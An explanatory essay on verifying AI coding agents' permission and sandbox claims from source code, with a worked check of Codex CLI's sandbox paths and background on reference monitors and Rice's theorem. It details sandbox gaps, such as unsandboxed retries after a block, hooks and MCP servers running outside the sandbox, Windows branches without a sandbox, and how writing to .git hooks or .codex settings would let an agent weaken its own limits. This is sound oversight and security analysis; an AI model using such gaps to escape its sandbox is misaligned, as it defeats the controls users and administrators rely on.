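# Checking AI agents' permission and sandbox claims against open-source code, and what such checks cannot show

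## Permission claims, sandbox claims and the parts of an agent that are public

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and an ordinary program carries them out. A coding agent reads and edits a project's files, runs commands in a terminal and fetches pages from the internet, often on the user's machine and with the user's access rights. It can therefore delete the wrong folder or send a password to a stranger. To reduce such risks, developers publish limits on what the agent can do, such as writing only inside the project folder or staying off the network until a person agrees. Some also publish the code that should enforce those limits, so outsiders can compare the code with the claims. What the comparison can show depends on exactly what the developer has claimed and how much of the agent lies outside the published code.

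### Model and harness

An agent consists of a model and a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything except the model, which in practice means the program that calls the model, runs its tools and applies limits. The paper studied the source code of eleven coding agents and found some subsystem for safety and permissions in each, though these subsystems vary enormously in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of about a hundred lines, has only caps on cost and on the number of steps. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, combines written rules, a second model that reviews requests, and sandboxes for three operating systems.

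The model is usually hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's servers and outsiders see only its outputs. To act, it emits a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. No file changes until the harness acts on that text. Outsiders can therefore learn something about an agent's limits by reading code, because many of those limits are in ordinary software rather than in the model's weights.

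Suppose a user asks for a bug fix and the model proposes to run `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The harness passes the call to its permission system, which allows it, refuses it or asks a person. If the call is approved, the harness runs the command, perhaps inside a sandbox, where the operating system, a container or a virtual machine restricts access to files, the network or processes. The output returns to the model, which proposes the next step. Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode* describes this loop for Claude Code, its coding agent, along with an experimental alternative, off by default, in which the model writes a short program that makes several tool calls in one step.

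Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026) traces the middle of the path in Codex's source at a pinned commit (one exact version, so that others can check the same text). One function selects a sandbox based on the operating system and the policy, which is the stated set of allowed actions. A second function wraps the command. On macOS, it produces a call to Apple's `sandbox-exec`, with the restrictions and the list of writable folders placed before the original command. If the command fails, a further check estimates whether the sandbox was the cause. The sandbox applies to the commands that the model proposes. Codex itself runs outside it, so the sandbox does not limit the effects of a mistake in the harness's own code.

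The permission system can still apply after the sandbox blocks an action. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code's sandbox blocks a network connection, the harness reports the blocked host to the model, which may propose running the command again without the sandbox. In manual mode, the user then sees a prompt. In a full-access mode, which turns off approval requests, the sandbox or both, the retry can go ahead without a prompt. Administrators and users can disable these retries.

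### Permissions, sandboxes and instructions

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from approvals, which determine when Codex must ask. Tabnine, which makes another coding agent, says the difference is that the program's own logic enforces approvals, while the kernel (the core of the operating system) or a container enforces the sandbox.

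The difference matters for a command such as `npm test`. A permission system allows or blocks a command before it runs, mostly based on its text. But `npm test` runs whatever script the project keeps under that name, so a rule that allows the command also allows the script. The sandbox restricts the running process, and its limits hold, in Anthropic's phrase, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". However, a sandbox doesn't check a command's purpose, so an agent can still ruin every file in a folder where it may write. Anthropic also warns that any arrangement with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. A person who reads the approval request might catch either problem.

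An instruction in a prompt is weaker than both. Along with the user's request, the harness sends the model standing text that may include a line such as "do not edit files outside the project". The model will often comply, but the line cannot block the edit if it does not. Zed's *Sandboxing*, written for the agent in the Zed code editor, makes the same contrast, explaining that the sandbox does not rely on the agent to follow instructions because the operating system blocks the access. Someone reading a repository has to distinguish a prompt file from an enforcement function, since both can contain the words "no network".

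Automatic reviewers fall in between, because code enforces a verdict that a model reaches. Codex can route approval requests to a reviewer model instead of the user, and Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier, also a model, judges actions. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's default policy in the Codex repository and states that the review fails closed, meaning that the action does not run if the check breaks or returns an unreadable answer. An outsider can look for that behaviour in the code. The code shows little about whether the reviewer judges well, because that depends on a hosted model.

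### The mechanisms behind the word "sandbox"

On macOS the usual mechanism is Seatbelt, which comes with the system and takes a profile of what a process may do. Linux has several mechanisms. Bubblewrap starts a process with its own restricted view of the file system and, if the harness sets that option, a network isolated from the real one. Landlock, a security module in the kernel, restricts which files a process may access. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a process makes to the kernel; Agent Safehouse found that Codex used it to restrict network access. On Windows, Codex starts commands under a restricted token, a version of the user's credentials with fewer rights.

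A container, such as one made with Docker, gives a program its own files and network rules but normally shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic rates it the strongest separation. One company may use several of these methods. Willison (2026), summarising an overview by Anthropic, lists gVisor (a layer between a container and the kernel) for the Claude.ai website, Seatbelt or Bubblewrap for Claude Code on a user's machine, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A statement that Claude "runs in a sandbox", without further detail, could therefore refer to any of them.

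### Four types of claim

The weakest claim a developer can make is that a feature exists. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* lists six Seatbelt profiles and a container option for Gemini CLI, Google's open-source terminal agent. But code for a feature can exist without ever running. Codewhale's *Sandbox threat model* acknowledges that the project's open repository contains a seccomp module and a design for a Windows helper, neither of which is used when the agent launches a command. The developers therefore do not advertise them as active sandboxes.

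A stronger claim is that the feature is on by default. According to OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, Codex CLI starts with a sandbox that denies network access and limits writes to the active workspace. Claude Code has a comparable sandbox, but Anthropic says it is off by default. The blogger DeepakNess quotes Google as saying, on a page from early 2026, that the terminal sandbox in Antigravity, its newer agent platform, is also off by default. Defaults can also be conditional. If a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the harness by default still runs commands unsandboxed when the machine lacks a component the sandbox needs. A separate setting prevents the harness from starting in that case.

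Claims about coverage concern which actions a limit applies to. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. Hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events) and local MCP servers (add-on programs that give the model more tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol) run with the user's full access. So the claim that everything Claude Code does is sandboxed is false if only the built-in sandbox is in use. To bring all of these actions inside one boundary, Anthropic advises users to run the whole of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

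Finally, an agent's developer may claim that certain people cannot switch a limit off. Devin, another coding agent, gives enterprise administrators a "Required" setting that forces the sandbox on for all users in the organisation. Claude Code offers something similar through managed settings, but a claim about these has to be specific because they don't all work the same way. For an on/off setting, the administrator's value wins. For a list, such as the folders that commands may read, the harness merges the administrator's entries with the user's, so a user can widen the policy unless a further lock applies. The user can usually also type a command at the agent's own shell prompt and run it outside the sandbox, as in any other terminal. A container configuration that a team shares in its repository does not force anyone to use the container. Anthropic describes it as "a convention rather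 than an enforcement boundary" because Claude Code will run without the container.

### Seven layers, most of them out of sight

Whether a claim is true for a given user on a given day depends on more than the source code.

| Layer | How it bears on a claim | What an outsider can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Contains the checks | All of it if the harness is open; otherwise fragments or nothing |
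| Shipped program: the compiled or packaged software that users install | May differ from the published source | The file, but often not a readable account of how it came from the source |
| Local configuration | Turns limits on or off, widens or narrows them | The available options and defaults, but not a particular user's choices |
| Server-side settings: configuration that the developer or an administrator sends from a server | Can change the limits without a new release | Documented options, but not the values in force |
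| Hosted model | Proposes actions and sometimes reviews them | Outputs only |
| Remote tools | Act on other machines, beyond the local sandbox | Each tool's description of itself, and its responses |
| Host machine | Supplies the mechanisms that enforce a sandbox | General requirements, but not the state of someone else's machine |

Codex is a small example of the gap between source and shipped program. Agent Safehouse found that Codex's JavaScript component is a thin launcher that finds and starts a compiled Rust program. The limits are in the Rust code, so someone who opened only the readable JavaScript would find none of them. It also found that "cloud requirements", which come from a server, take precedence over every local configuration file. An outsider can therefore learn from the source that a remote setting may override a local one, but not what any organisation has set.

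For remote tools, approval can depend on a label supplied by the tool's author. OpenAI states that a destructive call to an app or MCP tool always requires approval when the tool is labelled as destructive. If the author leaves the label off, the harness can implement that rule correctly and still not request approval.

Anthropic documents a restriction in Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, that can stop Bubblewrap from starting. Until the user lifts it, Claude Code either runs commands without the sandbox or, with the stricter setting, does not start. Before version 2.1.310, the program did not check for this restriction at startup, so its sandbox panel did not report the problem. Two people with the same software and settings could therefore have had different protection, depending on their host machines.

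### How open the agents are in late 2026

Codex CLI is the most open of these agents. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* notes that its repository is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse the code. In August, Bonamy and Choi (2026) confirmed on OpenAI's behalf in *Codex as a platform* that the command-line program, the official development kit and the server that connects other applications to the harness are all open source. Model access and managed services remain separate.

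Claude Code is only partly public. Its core is closed, apart from copies of a source snapshot that leaked in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has published the sandbox runtime as open source, and its current documentation, which covers changes up to version 2.1.315, still names that package as the basis of Claude Code's sandbox. Outsiders can therefore study how the runtime restricts a process, but it is harder to establish when the closed core calls it and with which settings. Anthropic's *Changelog* is also public and includes fixes to permission checks, but it gives only the developer's description of the code.

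Google has moved some users from an open tool, Gemini CLI, to a closed one, Antigravity CLI. Google (2026) announced in May that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and individual subscribers on 18 June. They were to move to Antigravity CLI, which is part of a platform with what Google calls a "server-side harness". Organisations with the relevant licences and customers with paid API keys kept access to Gemini CLI. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) objected to the move to proprietary software. Terminal Trove's *Antigravity CLI*, a directory entry with data from October, still lists the tool as proprietary.

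According to Enola, a developer wiki, Antigravity's permission system applies rules that deny an action first, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow it. Users can test that order, but outsiders can't check it in the source code, which isn't published. To the extent that the harness runs on Google's servers, even a complete copy of the terminal program would not show all of it.

| Agent | Open to inspection | Closed | Position since July 2026 |
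|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | The harness, including its permission system and sandbox code | Hosted model and managed services | Still open in August, according to Bonamy and Choi |
| Claude Code | Sandbox runtime, documentation and release notes | Core of the harness and hosted model | Sandbox still built on the open package, according to Anthropic |
| Antigravity CLI | Documentation | Harness and hosted model | Still proprietary in October, according to Terminal Trove |

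## What source code can prove in principle

Even with an agent's complete harness at a pinned commit, a perfect understanding of the programming language and unlimited time, a reviewer could prove only some claims about the agent's limits from the code. Computer scientists worked out most of the reasons long before language models existed, first for military computers with several users and later for software that governments use to make decisions about citizens.

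### A sandbox claim as a conditional

Take a developer's claim that its agent writes only inside the project folder. Spelled out, this is a conditional: if program *b* runs under configuration *c* on host *h*, then for every output the model could give, the effects stay within policy *P*. In symbols:

> for every *m*: E(*b*, *c*, *h*, *m*) ⊆ *P*

Here *m* is everything the model emits during a session, E is the set of resulting effects (files changed, connections opened, processes started), and ⊆ means that *P* allows all of them. If the claim is that the agent asks first, *P* must also cover the order of events, so that it allows a write outside the folder only after a person has agreed.

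Computer scientists call such a statement an invariant. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) defines an invariant as a fact about a program's behaviour that is true regardless of the program's internal state or input. For the harness, input includes the model's output, the contents of files and the replies of remote tools, so a careful version of the claim would cover every possible file content and tool reply as well as every model output.

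Developers' claims differ mostly in which configurations *c* they apply to. A feature exists if the statement holds under at least one configuration. It is on by default if the statement holds under the configuration a new user gets. Users cannot switch it off if the statement holds under every configuration they can bring about, which is much harder to show. Claims about coverage concern E instead, since they specify which tools' effects count.

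A reader starts from the source, however, and the statement is about a running program. Several assumptions connect the two:

1. The shipped program behaves as the source says. A compiler, or anyone who controls the build, could have changed it.
2. The program runs with the same versions of other software that the reader looked at. Kroll and colleagues note that one line of code can mean something radically different depending on the version of a single dependency, a piece of outside software that the program needs.
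3. The configuration in force is *c*, including any server-side settings.
4. The host has the mechanism that the harness relies on, and the mechanism works as documented.
5. The reader has counted every kind of effect. An agent with a hosted model has to send text to the developer's server to work at all, so "no network access" can be true of the commands it runs but not of the whole agent.
6. *P* matches what users took the developer's words to mean. Code is exact and promises in ordinary language usually aren't, so there can be room for argument even when the proof is sound.

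A reader can settle the second assumption if the repository has a file that lists exact versions. Most of the other assumptions need evidence from outside the repository, but checking them doesn't require any knowledge of the model.

### Why a hidden model may do no harm

If the harness keeps the effects within *P* "for every output", the reader doesn't need to know what a particular model emits. Operating systems work the same way, because their designers could not know which programs people would run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to agents. The model corresponds to the user, an untrusted party whose actions need mediation, and the program around the model corresponds to the kernel.

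Consider an imaginary agent with a single tool, which runs shell commands. The developer claims that no command can open a network connection. In the source, every tool call goes to one function, `run`, which starts the command in a sandbox without network access and returns an error if the sandbox fails to start. Whatever the model emits, one of three things happens:

- The text is not a valid tool call, and the harness runs nothing.
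- The text is a valid call but the sandbox does not start, and again nothing runs.
- The command runs in the sandbox, where the kernel refuses any connection that it or its child processes try to open.

These three cases cover every possibility, so the claim holds under the assumptions above. The proof would still hold if the developer replaced the hosted model.

Suppose the developer also claims that the agent never saves a password in the project's version history. The harness's only safeguard is one sentence in the standing prompt, "Never commit passwords." The sandbox doesn't prevent such a commit, because the version history is inside the project folder, where the agent may write. The model could output a command that commits a file containing a password, and nothing in the harness would stop it, so the claim is false as a statement about every possible output. The developer probably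 means that the model's actual outputs seldom or never do this. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the model, and the code can prove only that the harness sends the sentence.

Pirch and colleagues similarly describe the instruction files of the agents they examined as suggestions that later text in the model's context can override. The same reasoning applies to a second model added as a reviewer, since its verdict is also a model output.

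Sometimes a developer can turn the second sort of claim into the first. An ordinary program could scan every commit for strings in the format of known access keys and refuse any commit that contains one. "No commit contains a string in these formats" is provable from code, but it is narrower than "no passwords", because many passwords look like ordinary words. Kroll and colleagues find the same pattern in decisions about people, where a rule that a program must ignore an applicant's gender is easy to translate into a property of software, but a general duty not to discriminate is not. Limits on file and network access are mostly easy to translate, so we can reasonably expect code reading to prove more about them than about automated welfare or credit decisions.

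### Every route through one check

The proof about `run` depended on every tool call going through that function. The general form of this requirement comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson identified the main threat as a malicious user who already had access and could write programs. The operating systems of the time had no convincing defence against such a user. Their central programs had unrestricted access to memory, so a mistake anywhere in them could defeat the protection, and at 100,000 instructions or more they were too large and complex to validate.

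Anderson proposed what he called a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against what the user is authorised to do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for analysis and tests to assure that it is correct. The requirement that it always be invoked covers the operating system itself as well as users' programs.

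All three conditions apply to agents. An agent that can edit the file containing its own policy violates the first. Pirch and colleagues evaluated four general-purpose assistants, excluding coding agents because those run in more tightly controlled environments. In all four, the check on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so a fault in that code could compromise the check.

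Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published three years after Anderson's report, gave the second condition its current name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule also covers startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An agent with a "don't ask again" button does this, so anyone reading its code should find out when the harness discards the remembered answer.

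A reader of source code can check for complete mediation by listing the resources that the policy protects, finding every place where the program can reach one of them, and tracing each place back to see whether the check always comes first. If the imaginary agent gains a second tool that fetches web pages, and the harness makes those requests itself, the proof about shell commands is still correct, but the agent can now reach the network by a route outside the sandbox. Claude Code's hooks, which run outside its built-in sandbox, are a real example of such a route.

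Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that a program refuses anything it has no rule for. This makes the code easier to check, because the reader of a list of allowed commands has to consider only the entries on it, while the reader of a list of forbidden commands has to consider every command left off. Mistakes in a list of allowed commands also tend to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains. When a list of forbidden commands is wrong, it tends to let something through, and perhaps nobody notices in normal use.

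### How a sandbox shrinks the code that matters

Without a sandbox, the claim that `npm test` writes only inside the project folder depends on the test script, npm itself and every package the script loads. Few people could read all of that, and the agent may rewrite the script between runs. With a sandbox, the reader needs to check only the code that turns the configuration into restrictions, the function that wraps the command, and the operating system mechanism that enforces the restrictions. Anderson expected a similar gain from his design, in which only a small part of the operating system would have to be shown to be correct.

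The gain is smaller than it looks, though, because the operating system's mechanism is part of a kernel. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, far more than the systems that Anderson thought nobody could validate, so the sandboxes that coding agents use do not strictly meet his third condition. The harness's share of the work may be small enough to analyse, but the reader takes the kernel on trust, mainly because many other people depend on it and examine it. That trust seems reasonable for most purposes, but it could be misplaced.

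Anderson also considered virtual machines, which avoid some of this reliance on a shared system, but he thought they might restrict data sharing too much for some applications. Coding agents have the same problem because the agent and the user need to work on the same files. Once the user gives the virtual machine access to the project folder, the folder is inside *P* and the virtual machine doesn't protect it.

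### Rice's theorem and what it leaves possible

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, seems to rule out proofs of this kind. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given nontrivial property. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't, so "never writes outside the project folder" qualifies.

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will write a file outside a permitted folder. This follows from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish. Suppose a perfect checker existed. For any program *r*, we could build a program *q* that simulates *r* in memory, touching no files, and writes one file outside the folder if the simulation finishes. Program *q* would break the policy exactly when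 *r* finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs. It leaves room for proofs about particular programs, such as the three-case argument about `run`. An automatic checker can also work within this limit by answering "don't know" in hard cases. Developers can help by writing programs that are easy to reason about. Kroll and colleagues mention programming languages that make whole classes of mistakes impossible, and aviation software whose developers use such techniques to ensure that it never crashes. The most demanding option is for the developer to write a precise specification and a machine-checkable proof that the code meets it.

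In *Algorithms and the Law*, Desai, who also wrote *Trust but Verify* (2017) with Kroll, accepts that no tool can find every possible crash in every program. The practical lesson for lawyers is that this is "not a free pass" for developers. Others can still ask a developer to commit to building the software in a certain way, and then verify that the developer did so. For example, an agent's developer might promise that all commands start through one function, which is much easier to check than a promise that the agent is secure.

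A sandbox avoids the problem posed by the theorem. If *q* runs inside one, nobody needs to know whether *r* finishes, because the kernel blocks the write if it does. A reviewer can check the sandbox, which is a fixed program, instead of trying to answer an unanswerable question about an arbitrary one. A proof about a harness can therefore cover commands that nobody has read, including those the model has not written yet.

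### Refuting is easier than confirming

A claim about every model output is false if there is a single exception, such as one unguarded route from the output to a protected file. To confirm the claim, the reader must find every route and show that each goes through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because it means showing that the designer has anticipated every possible threat.

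A review that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it may sound. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in open-source software that much of the internet relied on. The project's reviewers missed it, and it then went unnoticed for two years, although anyone could read the code. Good commercial tools meant to catch that class of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they were built to detect. A long record of trouble-free use doesn't prove that software is secure either. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that people rarely attempt improper access in normal use, so they don't come across the paths that would allow it.

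A developer can sincerely believe that a limit holds and be wrong, much as an outside reader can. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation machine that regulators approved based on the manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed unsafe doses, and there were six accidents and three deaths.

Reading the source and testing the program can together establish more than either can alone. A test covers only the inputs that the tester tries. But if a reader can show from the source that the program treats a class of inputs in the same way, a test of one input is evidence about all of them. In the imaginary agent, `run` applies the same restrictions without examining the command, so a test with one command is evidence about the restrictions on every other. If `run` chose the restrictions by parsing the command, a tester would need many more cases and could never be sure of having found the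 ones that cause problems.

A refutation also rests on assumptions, mainly that the program can reach the unguarded route under the configuration in question. An unsafe function that is never called does not refute the claim. Likewise, Codewhale's seccomp module provides no protection because it is unused. The asymmetry reverses when the claim is only that a feature exists, because one working instance confirms it and only a search of the whole repository could refute it.

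### Does accountability require public code?

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that automated decisions, such as whom to audit for tax or who gets a visa, are made fairly. They were challenging what they saw as the dominant view among legal scholars, that transparency would make such decisions accountable.

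They argue that source code is "not sufficient" partly because it can mislead even experts. Programmers have held annual contests to write source code that hides malicious behaviour from a careful reader, and back doors have survived for years in commercial security products that specialists had reviewed. People who can read the published rule may still wonder whether anyone applied it to them, and the rule may be out of date by the time somebody has analysed it. If a system learns from data, its code shows the learning method but not the resulting rule.

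For agents, the doubt about whether the published rule was the one in use is serious, because the running program may differ from the published source. The objection about change is also serious, because developers can replace hosted models and server-side settings without a new release. The objection about learned rules applies fully to the model but not to limits enforced outside it.

Source code alone cannot show that an official running a visa lottery did not rerun the draw until a favoured applicant won. This objection about randomness mostly does not apply to a claim about every output of a model, because such a claim already allows for outputs that vary from run to run.

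The argument that disclosure is "not necessary" relies on cryptography. An authority can publish a commitment, a kind of sealed digest of its rule, before it makes any decisions, so that it cannot change the rule later without detection. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it applied the committed rule to a case without revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues use tools like these to redesign the US Diversity Visa Lottery so that outsiders could verify its procedure. They insist that designers build in such features from the start, because analysis of a finished program not designed for checking is always incomplete.

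A user can reach the same conclusion more simply by running a closed agent inside their own virtual machine, with no network access beyond the model's server. They can then be confident about where the agent's effects stop without seeing any of its source code. The earlier argument for why the hidden model is harmless also applies to the whole agent, because if the boundary holds for every program inside it, the user does not need to know what the agent's code does. The user still has to trust the virtual machine, and learns nothing about whether the agent's own permission system works.

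Defenders of public code answer some of these objections partly by arguing that secrecy is a poor foundation for security. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of it. Many reviewers can then examine the design safely, and a sceptical user can check that the system is adequate before relying on it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. This weakens the objection that people who know a rule will exploit it. Knowing which signs auditors look for helps tax cheats, but a working sandbox is just as effective against someone who has read its source.

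Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* that decision-makers who cite trade secrets or the risk of gaming to justify secrecy may be hiding self-serving behaviour. They propose a test for when a duty to disclose should apply despite those concerns. An agent's developer has a similar conflict of interest, because it benefits from a reputation for safety whether or not the agent's limits work.

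*Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so even well-designed technical tools cannot guarantee fair outcomes. Any proof that concerns only the program has a similar limit. For example, an AI agent that never leaves its folder can still ruin the work inside it.

Much of the disagreement arises because people expect different things from published code. Kroll and colleagues are right that publication does not prove that a system behaves as its owner says. The best argument for publication relies on a weaker claim, that it lets outsiders look for a counterexample. This is very useful for limits enforced outside the model, because anyone can read a published harness and show that a route is unguarded. If the harness is closed, outsiders have to find such routes by testing, without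 the code to show them where to look.

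## A worked check of one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI

OpenAI says that Codex CLI by default has no network access and writes only in the active workspace, and a reader can trace this claim to the code that enforces it. Agent Safehouse did much of this tracing in its analysis of 12 February 2026, which quotes Codex's source at one pinned commit. OpenAI's documentation and later changes to the code settle several questions that the analysis leaves open.

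The check has seven steps:

1. Fix a commit.
2. Restate the claim so precisely that a single counterexample would refute it.
3. Find the type that represents the policy in the code, because it lists every mode the program recognises.
4. Trace a tool call from the model's output to the point where the harness starts a process.
5. List every branch on that route that skips the sandbox, and every other route.
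6. Read the default values, including those of feature flags (settings that turn unfinished features on or off).
7. Record the file and line for each finding, together with the commit.

### Fixing the commit and restating the claim

The commit's identifier begins with 26d9bdd. Agent Safehouse also gives the latest version as 0.2.0-alpha.2, but that label probably comes from an old tag, because Codex reached version 0.115 about a month later. Anyone who looked up the version instead of the commit could be reading different code.

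OpenAI's wording leaves some room for interpretation. "Codex" could mean the whole program or only the commands it runs. OpenAI defines the sandbox mode as what Codex can do when it "executes model-generated commands", so the claim is about commands. The workspace is larger than its name suggests, since it includes temporary directories such as `/tmp` as well as the current folder. Codex can also go beyond either limit if someone approves. With these points filled in, the claim becomes:

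> When a new user runs Codex without changing any settings, any command the model proposes needs approval before it can write outside the current folder and the temporary folders or open a network connection.

In the earlier notation, E now includes only the effects of commands and their child processes, and *c* is the configuration of a new installation. The host *h* is not yet specified. OpenAI doesn't limit the claim to one operating system, so a failure on macOS, Linux or Windows would refute the general claim. The documentation is about three months newer than the commit, so a mismatch might mean that the code has changed since February, not that OpenAI has described it wrongly.

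The same page describes the sandbox more loosely as limiting "what it can touch", typically to the current workspace. But the default mode lets Codex read files almost anywhere, according to *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer. The description is true only if "touch" means "change", and a user with private documents elsewhere on the disk could easily assume that Codex can't read them.

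### The four policy modes

Codex represents the policy with a type called `SandboxPolicy`, which Agent Safehouse quotes with four variants:

- `ReadOnly`: commands can read files but not write them, and have no network access.
- `WorkspaceWrite`: commands can also write, but only to listed folders.
- `DangerFullAccess`: there is no sandbox.
- `ExternalSandbox`: Codex leaves enforcement to something outside it, such as a container.

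The type is a good place to start because it covers all four kinds of policy the program can represent. OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox* lists only three common modes: read-only, workspace-write and full access. According to *Inside the Codex Sandbox*, a secondary account from April 2026, the external mode is meant for automated systems where a container already isolates the agent, and Codex then enforces nothing locally. A user who chose this mode without such a container would have no sandbox.

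`WorkspaceWrite` is the variant that matters for the claim about defaults. Agent Safehouse quotes a code comment confirming that it includes `/tmp` and the user's own temporary folder unless someone excludes them. The analysis doesn't quote the default for network access. OpenAI documents it as off, and it is also false by default in *zerobox-protocol 0.3.1*, a third-party package whose policy type has matching fields. The package is supporting evidence, but a strict check would require reading the value at the pinned commit.

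### From a tool call to a running command

In the code that Agent Safehouse traced, the two functions already described are `select_initial`, which chooses the sandbox, and `transform`, which wraps the command. A third, `spawn_child_async`, clears the environment variables the process would inherit, sets a chosen list instead, and then starts the process.

This shows that one route leads through the sandbox. The claim also requires that commands proposed by the model have no other route. A code comment in *refactor: make bubblewrap the default Linux sandbox*, a March 2026 change to Codex, describes the sandboxing module as "a single, unified execution path". But the comment is only the developer's description. To test it, a reader would have to check for complete mediation, beginning with every place where the code starts a process.

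Agent Safehouse provides a good start on that search by listing eight kinds of process that Codex launches: shell commands, Git operations, the file-editing tool, the Linux sandbox helper, MCP servers, notification commands, an external text editor and the web browser. But its analysis does not show a caller-by-caller search. There is some reason to want one, because *Inside the Codex Sandbox* reports that release 0.106.0 fixed a flaw in which one way of running commands through a shell could lose the sandbox wrapper. Since 0.106.0 came before 0.115, the flaw may well have been present in February. Agent Safehouse lists known vulnerabilities as "None identified".

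The record of these findings should let someone else repeat the check:

| Finding | File at commit 26d9bdd |
|---|---|
| Choice of sandbox for each operating system | `codex-rs/core/src/exec.rs` and `codex-rs/core/src/safety.rs` |
| Start of the process | `codex-rs/core/src/spawn.rs` |
| Arguments for the Linux sandbox helper | `codex-rs/core/src/landlock.rs` |
| Extra rules when macOS commands have network access | `seatbelt_network_policy.sbpl` |

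Agent Safehouse names the files but gives no line numbers, so the last step of the procedure is unfinished. OpenAI's *Windows Sandbox*, the change that introduced a Windows sandbox, includes line numbers in its description, such as `core/src/safety.rs:19`. A line number is useful only with its commit, because adding or removing lines above it changes the number. File names go out of date too. According to *Inside the Codex Sandbox*, OpenAI's developers had moved the Landlock code into a separate sandboxing module by release 0.117.0.

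### What the macOS profile allows

On macOS, Codex calls `sandbox-exec` by its full path, `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`, so a different program with the same name elsewhere on the machine cannot take its place. The profile that Agent Safehouse quotes begins with `(deny default)`, which refuses everything that no later rule allows. The rules that follow let a command:

- start child processes, which inherit the same restrictions
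- send signals to other processes in the same sandbox
- read preferences and facts about the hardware
- use a terminal
- write to `/dev/null`, which discards whatever it receives

None of these rules allows a network connection or a write to an ordinary file. The profile denies anything its rules don't allow, as Saltzer and Schroeder advise, so a reader checking the network half of the claim need only confirm that no rule grants network access.

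In workspace-write mode, Codex adds a rule that allows writing in particular folders, which it calls writable roots. In Agent Safehouse's example, these are the project folder, `/tmp` and the user's temporary folder. Inside the project folder, the rule excludes `.git` and `.codex`, so both stay read-only.

These exceptions protect the sandbox itself. The `.git` folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example when the user next saves a version. Such a script would run with the user's full access, outside the sandbox. The `.codex` folder can contain the project's settings for Codex, including sandbox settings. An agent that could write to either folder could weaken its own limits, which would violate Anderson's condition that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

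OpenAI added this protection in stages. The first version, *feat: make .git read-only within a writable root when using Seatbelt*, covered `.git` only when it was a folder. In some projects, `.git` is instead a file that points to a folder elsewhere. A later change, *feat: if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root*, added `.codex`. According to OpenAI's current documentation, the protection covers both forms of `.git`, the folder that a `.git` file points to, and a third folder, `.agents`. However, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes newer permission profiles in which users can explicitly override the protection for `.codex`, which otherwise stays read-only in any profile based on the standard workspace profile.

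Turning on network access slightly loosens the limit on writing, because the profile then permits writes to a cache folder outside the workspace. It also gains rules for looking up addresses and checking certificates. If the user configures a network proxy, the profile instead allows connections only to the proxy's port on the same machine, and the proxy controls which traffic it forwards.

### Branches that skip the sandbox

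The function `get_platform_sandbox` contains the clearest exception. It returns Seatbelt on macOS and the Linux sandbox on Linux. On Windows it returns the restricted-token sandbox if a feature flag is on, and `None` otherwise. On any other system it returns `None`.

So at this commit the claim fails on Windows when the flag is off. *Windows Sandbox* introduced the flag as an experimental feature that users could opt into. Agent Safehouse does not record whether it was still off by default in February, so it is unclear how many people the exception affected. Without a sandbox, Codex did not necessarily have unrestricted access. Wiesen recalls that in September 2025, when there was no sandbox, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or turn on full access. The permission system could replace the sandbox only for people willing to answer all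 those requests.

Even with the flag on, the protection depends on which Windows sandbox is in use. Wiesen describes two designs. The "unelevated" one needs no administrator rights. Codex creates a special identity for the sandbox, and Windows enforces the write limit by allowing a write only if both the user and that identity have permission for the folder. The network protection relied on settings that ordinary tools respect but other programs can ignore, and Wiesen calls it "advisory".

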